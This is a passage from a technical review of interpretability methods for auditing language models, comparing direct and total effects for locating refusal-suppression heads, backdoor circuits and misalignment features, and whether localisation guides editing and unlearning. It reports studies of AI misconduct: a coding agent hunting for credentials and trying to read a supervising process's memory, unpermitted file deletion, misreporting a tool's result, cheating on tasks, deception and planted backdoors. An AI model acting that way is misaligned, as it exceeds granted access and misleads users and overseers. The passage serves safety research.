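To find a backup B, an auditor must first ablate A, the component it backs up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement taken one component at a time on the intact model. Its search needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. It ranked the backup name movers much better than the best method that used only the intact model (0.94 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance). But the auditor has to choose which group of components to remove first. Direct effects are one way to do this, as with the name movers, although they would not find the early heads.

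A second search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to tell living things from objects. It then removed each model's circuit and searched again, but recovered almost none of the behaviour. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it were spread over many more connections, or if it showed up only on other data or under another measure.

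### Actual causes in real networks

Applying Halpern's definition by brute force looks infeasible. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or free to react, so n variables allow about 3ⁿ combinations. Two studies from 2026 make progress on this problem in different ways.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find every minimal actual cause exactly. Their algorithm calculates the range of outputs that a group of combinations could produce, and discards the whole group if none of them could change the prediction. It solved every test with up to 28 variables within three minutes, while trying combinations one by one failed beyond 20. The variables are true-or-false features of the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, and the causal links between them have to be known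 in advance, so an auditor could not yet use the algorithm on the heads of a language model.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate method for attention heads. It scores groups of heads while freezing random selections of later heads at their original values, then averages the results. In the drink task, plain ablation gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With freezing, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which fits the ordinary judgement about which heads were responsible for the output.

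Scoring many groups is slow, so they also trained a search to choose which heads to include, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for ablating each head separately. On two smaller models, the search was slower than separate ablation.

The gain in accuracy was modest. Across 15 combinations of model and task, removing the heads chosen by the search scored 0.65 for damage to the task, compared with 0.64 for heads chosen by separate ablation. When the score also penalised damage to other tasks, the search scored 0.48 and separate ablation 0.47, though tuning the search's settings for each task raised its score to 0.54. Freezing all the eligible later heads made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it helped the search find heads specific to the task but made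 the other scores worse. Testing heads one at a time was therefore nearly as good on average for these ordinary tasks, and the main reason to use the more elaborate search is to handle behaviours with strong backups.

Even an exact method may not identify a single cause. In the tests that Strobel and colleagues completed, 68.7% of predictions had more than one minimal cause and only 13% had exactly one. The remaining 18.3% had none, because no change the definition allows would have moved the prediction far enough.

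## Which parts get blamed for unsafe behaviour under each measure?

Most of the evidence on how direct and total effects differ comes from harmless tasks, such as working out who receives a drink. Researchers studying unsafe behaviour also use both measures, but rarely on the same parts of a model. Readers usually have to examine the method closely to tell whether the researchers would have blamed the same parts using the other measure.

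### Heads that suppress a refusal

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied why some of these models comply with dangerous requests. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it is about to refuse:

P(refusal) = sigmoid(W · h + b),

where h is the residual stream after the last layer at one token, W is a learned list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The probe was right on more than 95% of the examples kept back for testing.

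Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the estimated chance of refusal rose to about the same level as in well-aligned ones and stayed there, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. The same tokens close the reasoning about harmless requests, where they saw no cliff, so they suspected that certain attention heads were bringing in information from earlier in the text.

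The probe may partly detect dangerous topics rather than refusal, because its refusal examples all came from dangerous requests and its compliance examples from harmless ones. The high level before the cliff could then mean only that the model recognises the danger. The cliff itself is harder to explain this way, because the topic doesn't change in the last few tokens.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues took what each head added to the residual stream at the cliff, Δh, and gave it to the probe by itself:

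s = W · Δh + b.

This score is a direct effect because no other component runs again. It has the same form as direct logit attribution, with the probe's weights in place of the difference between two tokens' vectors. The constant b is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But the score measures the effect on the probe's estimate, not on the logits, and these effects could differ if the probe uses something that the model's final step doesn't use.

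Yin and colleagues found that a small share of heads had strongly negative scores. They named these refusal suppression heads and found them scattered across the deeper layers. The method would be more likely to pick out deep heads anyway, because early components seldom contribute directly to the model's answer.

The direct measure identifies the attention heads that deliver the signal for an unsafe answer, but not where that signal began. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Something in the reasoning therefore contributes to the unsafe answer. But activations in the middle of the reasoning can reach the final position only through attention heads, so their direct effect there is zero, like that of part U in the four-part model.

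### What happened when the heads were removed

Yin and colleagues then switched off the heads with the most negative scores and let the rest of the model react, which measures the group's total effect. Switching off 3% of heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Before this, two of their models gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of plainly worded dangerous requests, and to 19% and 38% of disguised ones. Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's estimate of refusal. They didn't test written answers at that level, because a model with so many heads switched off may stop producing coherent text.

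Yin and colleagues selected the heads using the direct measure, and the total effect showed that the heads matter as a group, but not that each one does. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31, and some of those could play no part in the unsafe behaviour. Yin and colleagues also rescaled the output after each ablation to keep its size stable, which may have strengthened whatever remained. They describe no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ablating these heads in particular.

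*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) investigates why models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge when they would refuse to discuss the same subject in an open answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the ten heads that most strongly drive the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and signs of refusal returned. As a control, ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed little. The targeted ablation had a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B.

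Even in Llama, most of the letter's probability remained, either because other parts also supported it or later parts compensated. The study traces the behaviour to an instruction in the prompt to reply with a single letter. An auditor could fairly blame either the heads or the instruction, but a ranking of components could include only the heads.

Yin and colleagues mention self-repair as a drawback of ablation, because if later components take over suppressing refusals, ablation will improve safety less than the heads' scores suggest. They mention two other drawbacks: the same activations serve several purposes, so removing them may harm unrelated abilities, and existing software isn't built for such interventions.

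They don't report how much self-repair occurred, although they could easily measure it with their probe. Before the sigmoid, the probe's score is a sum of contributions. Suppose the score is −1 at the cliff, which means a 27% chance of refusal, and three heads contribute −1 each. Removing them should raise the score to 2, or 88%. If the measured score is only 0.5, or 62%, the rest of the model has offset half of the expected gain. The auditor would have to turn off the rescaling for this test. Their large reduction in harmful answers shows only that any repair was incomplete, so it could still have been substantial.

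They also acknowledge that they looked mainly at heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of dangerous requests with refusals to answer for lack of knowledge. It scores heads by how far they write along directions associated with each kind of refusal, which is again a direct measure, and finds that most heads contribute very little. MLPs in late layers also contribute, most visibly to the part specific to missing knowledge. A search restricted to heads can't identify an MLP as responsible, whether it measures direct or total effects.

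### Scoring heads by ablation

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, describe a score that starts from the total effect instead. They attribute it to Zhou and colleagues, who named it Ships, for Safety Head Importance Score. In the form that Yu and colleagues give, the score for a head h is the average over harmful prompts of

max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal | do(h = ∅))),

where do(h = ∅) means ablating the head. Every later component reacts, so the difference is a total effect with its sign reversed.

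The "max" has a large influence on who gets blamed. If ablating a head makes refusal more likely, the head scores zero on that prompt. Refusal suppression heads are exactly the heads whose removal should have this result, so Ships would give them a score near zero even if there were no self-repair at all. It is a search for heads that support refusals. An auditor who compared its results with those of Yin and colleagues would find two very different lists, partly because the measures differ and partly because the methods look for opposite things:

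| Kind of head | Direct score from the probe | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Late, writes against refusal | Strongly negative | Near 0 |
| Late, writes for refusal, no backup | Strongly positive | High |
| Late, writes for refusal, has a backup | Strongly positive | Near 0 |
| Early, alerts later parts to the danger | Near 0 | High |

Ships also measures probabilities, which can make important heads look unimportant. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6, and two heads contribute 3 each. Removing one head lowers the chance of refusal only from 99.8% to 95.3%, so each head scores less than 0.05 although it supplied half of the log-odds.

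Yu and colleagues also describe a score for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The score uses the same intervention as Ships, but they call the result an indirect effect.

### Searching for a whole circuit

Yu and colleagues criticise methods that pick out isolated heads or neurons, and their own method, SafeSeek, tests many parts at once. Every head or neuron gets a switch. Training then looks for settings that minimise

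average KL(full model, circuit) + λ Σ m(u),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are, m(u) is the switch for part u, and λ is the price of leaving a switch on. Parts that are off output nothing, and the others react. This is a joint ablation of everything outside the circuit, so it can expose groups that single ablations miss.

It can also blame the wrong member of a group. In the four-part model, the full model's margin for the unsafe answer is 2. A circuit of U and A gives a margin of 3, because it leaves out C, which lowers the margin. A circuit of U and B gives exactly 2, because B switches on when A is off. This objective would select the second circuit, which is just as small and reproduces the output better. The auditor would then blame B instead of A, even though A produced the answer and B did nothing in the original run.

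Searching for the smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour gives another result, U alone. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of search for refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit that could still refuse with everything else switched off had 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. The set whose removal stopped most refusals had 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. They treat the two sets as the same safety circuit, but at most about a tenth of the heads in the second can belong to the first.

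The result also depended on which units the search could remove. When it could remove only heads, it removed 8.89% of them and harmful answers reached only 60.2%. When it could remove only neurons (a term that Yu and colleagues extend to units inside attention blocks), removing 0.32% of them raised harmful answers to 96.1%. Neither Ships nor the probe score examines neurons, the units for which the smallest removal had the largest effect.

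Backdoors are a cleaner test because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. One of their backdoors made Llama refuse any request that began with a nonsense phrase. Removing 0.42% of neurons reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero, or to 0.4% on a different set of questions, and barely changed the model's score on a mathematics test. Removal was less effective against a backdoor that made the model misclassify news articles written in a poetic style. That backdoor still worked 15.2% of the time, and 30.1% on articles from another source, so some of the parts that sustain it must have been outside the removed set. Direct effects would also be unlikely to reveal the parts that recognise a trigger early in the prompt.

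### Features behind misaligned answers

Some searches measure neither effect. Yu and colleagues describe two scores for "safety neurons" that compare how active a neuron is, either in an aligned and an unaligned model or on harmful and harmless requests. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing had similarly compared a model before and after problematic training, selected the features whose activity had changed most, and then steered with each one to see whether it affected behaviour. But a feature's activity can change a lot without affecting behaviour, and the features that affect it most may not be among those selected.

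Their 2025 study therefore estimates causal effects from the start, using only the misaligned model. The exact quantity they want is

ΔL = L(a · d ← ā · d) − L(a · d),

where L is the loss on a given answer, d a feature's direction, a the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā the average activation. The arrow means that the average replaces the actual value along that direction. All later layers then react, so ΔL is a total effect of mean ablation. If it is positive, removing the feature makes the answer less likely.

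In practice they use the slope-based estimate described earlier, which takes less compute: −(g · d)((a − ā) · d), where g is the slope of the loss at a. It approximates a total effect because the backward pass multiplies the slopes along each route from that point to the answer, including routes through later heads and MLPs, and adds the products. Like attribution patching in general, it misses backups that switch on only after a larger change.

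The direct measure would have found almost none of these features, because a feature at any prompt token except the last can affect the answer only through attention.

### What could cause an answer and what did

The activations in the prompt are identical for the misaligned and the acceptable answer, because a model reads from left to right and the answer has not begun. Only the slopes differ, so when Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned one's, the result simplifies to

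−((g − g′) · d)((a − ā) · d),

where g′ is the slope for the acceptable answer. This estimates how strongly the feature favours one answer over the other, much as a margin compares two tokens. They averaged it over the prompt's tokens, then over 35 pairs of answers from the model trained on inaccurate health information, and over 148 pairs from the model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

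Because of how it is calculated, the score also cannot explain why one run produced a good answer and another a bad one. Every feature in the prompt was equally active before both answers, so the difference came from the random choice of tokens. The score identifies which features in the prompt made a misaligned answer likely enough to be sampled. It leaves out any feature that became active only while the model was writing the answer.

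In both studies, the top 100 features chosen by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 chosen by differences in activity. The average change was also larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing weren't surprised, because only attribution selects for causal influence. Their test also favours attribution somewhat, since steering measures causal influence too.

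Because attribution multiplies the slope by how active the feature was, it can rank features differently from the slope alone. In this invented example, both features promote the misaligned answer:

| Feature | Slope of the loss | Activity above average | Ranking by slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −5 | 0 | First | 0 |
| Y | −1 | 3 | Second | 3 |

Part X could have a larger effect than part Y, but on this prompt only Y contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on the model's own answers rather than on text written by a researcher or another model. An auditor should follow this advice, because a slope calculated for a different answer doesn't explain the one the model gave.

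"Activity" here means how far the whole activation extends along a feature's direction, a simplification that ignores the sparse autoencoder's encoder. If two features' directions overlap with a cosine of 0.3, and the second feature has an activity of 10, the activation extends 3 units along the first direction even if the autoencoder lists the first feature as off. Some of the blame for a feature can therefore go to other features whose directions overlap with it. If bad training raised a feature equally on every prompt, and the average ā comes from the same model, the difference a − ā is zero and the feature gets no blame. Comparing the model with its earlier version would reveal the change.

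The "provocative" feature, the strongest for steering a model towards either behaviour, also ranked first by attribution in both studies. The steering experiments used separate, well-behaved models, so they show what the feature could do there, whereas the attribution scores estimate what it did in the misaligned models. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence that the feature contributed to the unsafe behaviour than either would be alone.

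The feature's label is less certain than its effects. The texts that activate the feature most are political commentary. Its label comes from what models write when researchers amplify it, which GPT-5 described as aggressive and incendiary, and from the tokens it directly promotes, such as "outrage" and "screaming". Those tokens reflect a direct effect on the logits, while the ranking reflects an estimated total effect, and the two need not match. An example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows how this mismatch can mislead. Two features seemed at first to be about the colour blue, and a third turned out to represent colour in general. Inhibiting only one of the three changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red". One of the others had "blue" among its top tokens but seemed to represent red, green and blue as a group.

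### A feature that both promotes and prevents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies steering to a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. A user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model said it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the process supervising it.

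Several features were active during the search. One represented unsafe or risky code and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the other process's memory. Others represented persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding a reward. An auditor who looked only at activity could blame any of them. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

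The steering experiment on this episode changed the strength of the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Subtracting the feature reduced the search for credentials, as one would expect if it promoted the behaviour, but adding it also reduced the search. After the subtraction, the model didn't consider reading the memory and tried to finish the task by ordinary means, whereas adding the feature often made it stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the text incoherent, so they weren't a sign that the model had broken down.

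In other settings, strengthening a feature moderately made a bad action more frequent, but strengthening it further made the action less frequent. Anthropic proposes that such features represent an idea, which makes the model more likely to act on it, and also carry a negative association, which triggers a refusal at high strength. In support, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions, and the ten closest were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the overlap is small, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13 for the top three, so the refusals themselves are better evidence.

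Like the contraceptive pill, such a feature works by two opposing routes, but here the balance between them depends on the dose. Suppose that a feature with activity x adds 4x to the margin for a reckless action, and that a later refusal mechanism subtracts x². At the original activity of 2, the margin is 8 − 4 = 4. The measures then give:

| Change to the feature | Direct effect | Total effect | Estimate from the slope |
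|---|---|---|---|
| Removed (2 to 0) | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Doubled (2 to 4) | +8 | −4 | 0 |

The direct effect correctly shows that the feature promotes the action, but overstates the effect of removing it. The total effect depends on whether the feature is amplified or reduced. An auditor who only amplified it would conclude that it prevents reckless behaviour. The relevant comparison for blame is between the original run and the same run with the feature removed.

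The last column shows how attribution can miss an important feature. If both increasing and decreasing a feature reduce the behaviour, the original run is near a peak, where the slope is close to zero, so latent attribution could give a low score to a feature whose removal would have stopped the action. The dual-role feature doesn't follow the straight-line law from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, so an auditor would have to test several strengths in both directions.

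Subtracting the feature differs from ablating it. Anthropic added steering vectors at every token, whether or not the feature was active there, and a large subtraction can push the activation along the feature's direction below its normal range. A more precise test would set the feature to zero or its average only where it was active, then rerun the episode.

### Effects that pass through the model's own words

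Anthropic also looked for what drives destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. Steering with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent, while directions for frustration, paranoia or a careful personality made them less frequent.

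These directions probably work by changing how much the model reasons before it acts. Negative emotions and careful personalities led it to write more reasoning first, which usually made the risks more prominent. The effect therefore passes through text that the model writes and then reads. Measuring direct effects at the destructive command would probably identify the parts that produce the command but miss the influence of a calm mood some tokens earlier. Steering captures this indirect effect because the model generates the whole continuation while steered.

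Anthropic also compared similar transcripts without steering. Positive emotion directions were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought, while directions for negative emotions and carefulness were less active. The evidence from steering that these directions can affect the behaviour is therefore stronger, because they also varied in the expected way when it occurred without steering. However, the comparison is observational, and other differences between the transcripts might explain the result.

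Training also makes it harder to find the features responsible. Anthropic resampled transcripts of several kinds of misconduct using the model from before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common, while concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. But researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect under steering had no clear relation to how much its activity had shifted.

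A feature that promoted an action in one version of a model may not do so in the next, even if its label and activity are unchanged, so an auditor who compares activity between versions can blame the wrong features. In some cases, Anthropic had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour, which attributes the behaviour to the examples that shaped a component rather than to the component itself.

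A later Anthropic system card reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Given the steering results, this activity alone should not count as evidence that the features involved are to blame, since the same feature may make an action more likely at one steering strength and less likely at another.

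### Attribution graphs without interventions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses attribution graphs to investigate two strange behaviours. In the first, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

Anthropic concluded from the graph that the model had drawn on its own calculation without intending to deceive. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it reported the result, one route carried "ends in 92" from the tool's output and another carried "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation, and the answer followed the second. The deception features shown alongside the graph became active after the model had written 491. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so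 that activity can't have caused the false report, though it might affect what the model writes next.

The second case was what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 and then answered 48, which the training data had wrongly rewarded. The graph traced that answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

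Anthropic does not report changing the features in the graph in either case to see whether the answer changed. The supporting evidence came partly from an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. In the triangle case, the oracle's description gave 48 as the standard answer. In the tool case, the oracle's descriptions of the tokens after 491 mentioned deception, and when researchers had the model write the user's next message, the model expressed doubt that the output was really 491. This supports the claim that the model represented its report as false, but is only weak evidence of which route produced the report.

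Anthropic used steering elsewhere in the same audit to inhibit directions related to the model's awareness of being tested, with unrelated directions as a control. Inhibiting one of the awareness-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. This experiment tested a different hypothesis, so it doesn't confirm the graphs.

The graphs therefore give plausible accounts of which active features contributed, with attention held fixed, but they don't measure what would happen without those features. The tool case still lacks a test in which an auditor removes the "ends in 91" feature at the question and lets the model continue. If the model then reported 492, the early calculation was necessary for the false report. If it still reported 491, it may have recalculated the answer after seeing the tool's output, in which case the graph would show a real contributor but not the backup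 calculation.

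## Is the part to blame the right place to make a repair?

An auditor who has traced an unsafe answer to a component will usually want to stop the model from giving that answer again. Developers can try to do this by changing the model's weights, either through model editing, which replaces one piece of stored knowledge with another, or through unlearning, which trains the model to lose some knowledge or behaviour while keeping everything else. Both methods require developers to choose which weights to change. Experiments since 2023 suggest that choosing the component that caused the problem, though it is the obvious choice, is often no better than choosing at random.

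### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model already knew and used causal tracing to find where it held each one. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that works by insertion. Instead of a second prompt, it uses the same prompt with random noise added to the words that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer. Hase and colleagues then restored the original MLP outputs at one token in five neighbouring layers. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

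tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy)).

In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a group of layers raised the probability to 46.2%, those layers would score 0.5. This score measures a total effect because the model recomputes everything after the restored layers.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP. They measured success as

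rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before)),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

If the assumption were right, edits would work best where the tracing effect was largest. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

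These figures make the case against tracing look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for any measure to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact, and three other editing methods. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never accounted for more than an extra 3.2%.

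They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could therefore store a given fact, even if only some do. They acknowledge that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They conclude more broadly that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while an editor needs to know where a change would best alter the answer.

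Later studies have found further problems with tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is with three differently worded prompts, and the results pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. How well tracing predicts editing success also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across the layers of two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Even the higher figure compares whole layers, so it doesn't show that tracing a fact finds the best place to edit it.

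An edit that makes a model behave safely is also poor evidence that the edited part caused the unsafe behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model with 1,024 attention heads answer more truthfully. With a simple steering method, changing 16 heads chosen by probes worked much better than changing 16 random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each group, the random heads often did just as well, and both groups came close to the results of training the full model. They then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient on their own, none of which the probes would have picked.

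### Looking a fact up and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but proposed a better one. They built on research that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a prompt names an athlete, MLPs in early layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later heads and MLPs extract the sport, carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

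Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in order to locate the lookup stage. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so the researchers selected the MLPs in that range and trained only those to forget who plays basketball. For comparison, they applied the same training to components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, keeping the number of parameters equal. They also applied it to all MLPs and to the whole model.

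| Components trained | Basketball players still recalled, original wording | Still recalled, multiple choice | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

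Editing the components that attribution patching identified gave a perfect repair when the test used the original wording. But the model still gave the right sport for more than three quarters of the players when the same question was multiple choice. Editing the lookup MLPs was far more robust to this change in format. Training the whole model was nearly as robust, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about two points. The results are stronger evidence against editing the traced components than for limiting the edit to part of the model.

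Guo and colleagues also tested whether edits survive retraining. They first trained the models to give the wrong sport for certain athletes, then retrained them on the correct sport for half of those athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Training the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive with editing the lookup MLPs. On a broader set of facts, no more than 7% returned after any of the edits, so that test showed little difference between the methods.

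Probes help to explain the difference. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. The edits had mainly disrupted the model's usual way of retrieving the fact, and a new question format or a little retraining could let the model retrieve it another way.

### Why total effects led to the wrong place

Both tracing methods aim to measure total effects, although Guo and colleagues describe causal tracing as finding components with high direct importance. They suggest that tracing does not single out the lookup stage because lookup is too spread out, whereas many facts share the same extraction components. This may be surprising, since total effects include the influence of early components that work only through others, such as U in the four-part model.

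Suppose five early MLPs each write evidence that an athlete plays basketball, and one late head gives the answer if it receives evidence from at least three. Ablating any one MLP doesn't change the answer, so each has a total effect of zero. Ablating the head removes the answer. An auditor relying on total effects would edit the head and leave all five MLPs in place, and another head could still use their evidence to answer a multiple-choice question.

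Direct effects would not help here either, because the head writes directly to the logits and the MLPs do not. More generally, direct effects tend to lead an auditor to late layers, which may be poor places to edit. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that unlearning worked badly when restricted to the last two layers, even though the slopes there were large.

Guo and colleagues did better by changing the outcome they measured. They looked for what creates the model's internal representation of the fact, not only what affects the answer. For facts too varied for a probe, they used path patching in two steps. They first found the components with large direct effects on the logits, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then measured how much each MLP affected the answer through those components, and edited the MLPs with the largest effects. Direct effects therefore helped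 them find the right place to edit, although the components with the largest direct effects were not the right ones to edit.

Their explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For one set of 16 facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters, so it had not missed the lookup stage.

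### Editing the weights that hold the knowledge

Two studies planted knowledge in weights that the researchers had chosen, so its location was known. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about invented authors by training only a random tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They then tried to remove the facts by training either the same vectors or a different random tenth. With four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting these facts and keeping others was about the same in both cases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Changing weights that never held a fact can apparently stop a model from giving it.

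Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts came back, but Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights and checked whether three leading unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. On their scale, 1 means a method singled out the right weights perfectly and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. In the smaller of their two models, all three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, even though the strongest had suppressed most of the email addresses. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

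Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times. For email addresses, the method that edited the right weights leaked the least. For numerical details, the best ordinary method leaked just as little.

These findings are compatible if the location of a repair has little effect on a model's output immediately afterwards but more effect on what the model can relearn. This is the most likely reading, but it is uncertain because the studies also differ in their training methods and in how finely they divided the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports it with results on knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely altered the vectors that encoded a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made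 it harder to extract.

An auditor doesn't usually know which weights hold the knowledge, and may never find a small set that does. Boglioni and colleagues knew because they had confined it to particular weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may spread knowledge widely. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes a component's causal involvement from its suitability for editing. It supplements causal tracing with weight transplantation, which tests the parameters themselves, before choosing where to unlearn.

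### Hazardous knowledge and unwanted behaviour

Total effects can still contribute to a useful repair. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They paired each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and patched activations in both directions. Their score for a component was

C = C(removal) + β C(insertion),

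where β sets the weight given to insertion. Both terms are total effects. They used the score to narrow the search from layers to blocks to individual weight matrices, then trained only selected weights, in directions that should disturb other abilities least.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. A standard method that trained the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right components, because Das and Roy combined several techniques and mainly compared their method with other unlearning methods. Their repair slowed relearning but did not prevent it.

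Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, compared the two more directly by training either the components they had located or an equal number of random ones. After unlearning hazardous biology, the model failed 73.6% of the questions if the located components had been trained and 71.6% if random ones had. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the failure rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. Locating the components therefore helped slightly in removing knowledge and hardly at all in removing the skill.

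They attribute this to circuits moving during training. When they fine-tuned models without restrictions, the important attention components changed a great deal and the important MLP components much less. An auditor's map may therefore be out of date before the repair is finished, especially for behaviour that depends on attention. Chen and colleagues got better results on arithmetic when they chose components from a model that had already been fine-tuned. This supports their explanation, but it requires an extra round of fine-tuning to choose the components.

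The same problem affects attempts to protect a behaviour. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that protecting the layers where they had located refusal did not preserve refusal under deliberately harmful fine-tuning, but did help when a few harmful examples entered the training data by accident.

How much a repair damages other abilities depends on the whole model as well as the part being edited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. Unlearning the target knowledge did less damage to other knowledge in models whose representations of different knowledge overlapped less. A component that is entirely to blame for an unsafe answer may still be a bad place to edit if harmless answers also rely on it.

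A repair that works at first may not last. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models to stop deceiving users and added a training term meant to resist relearning. One model, QwQ, had a deception rate of about 4% after retraining on ten examples of the old behaviour, but about 85% after twenty-five. In the other model, the method still halved the deception that returned. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that training on harmless instructions was enough for most unlearned models to recover forgotten knowledge.

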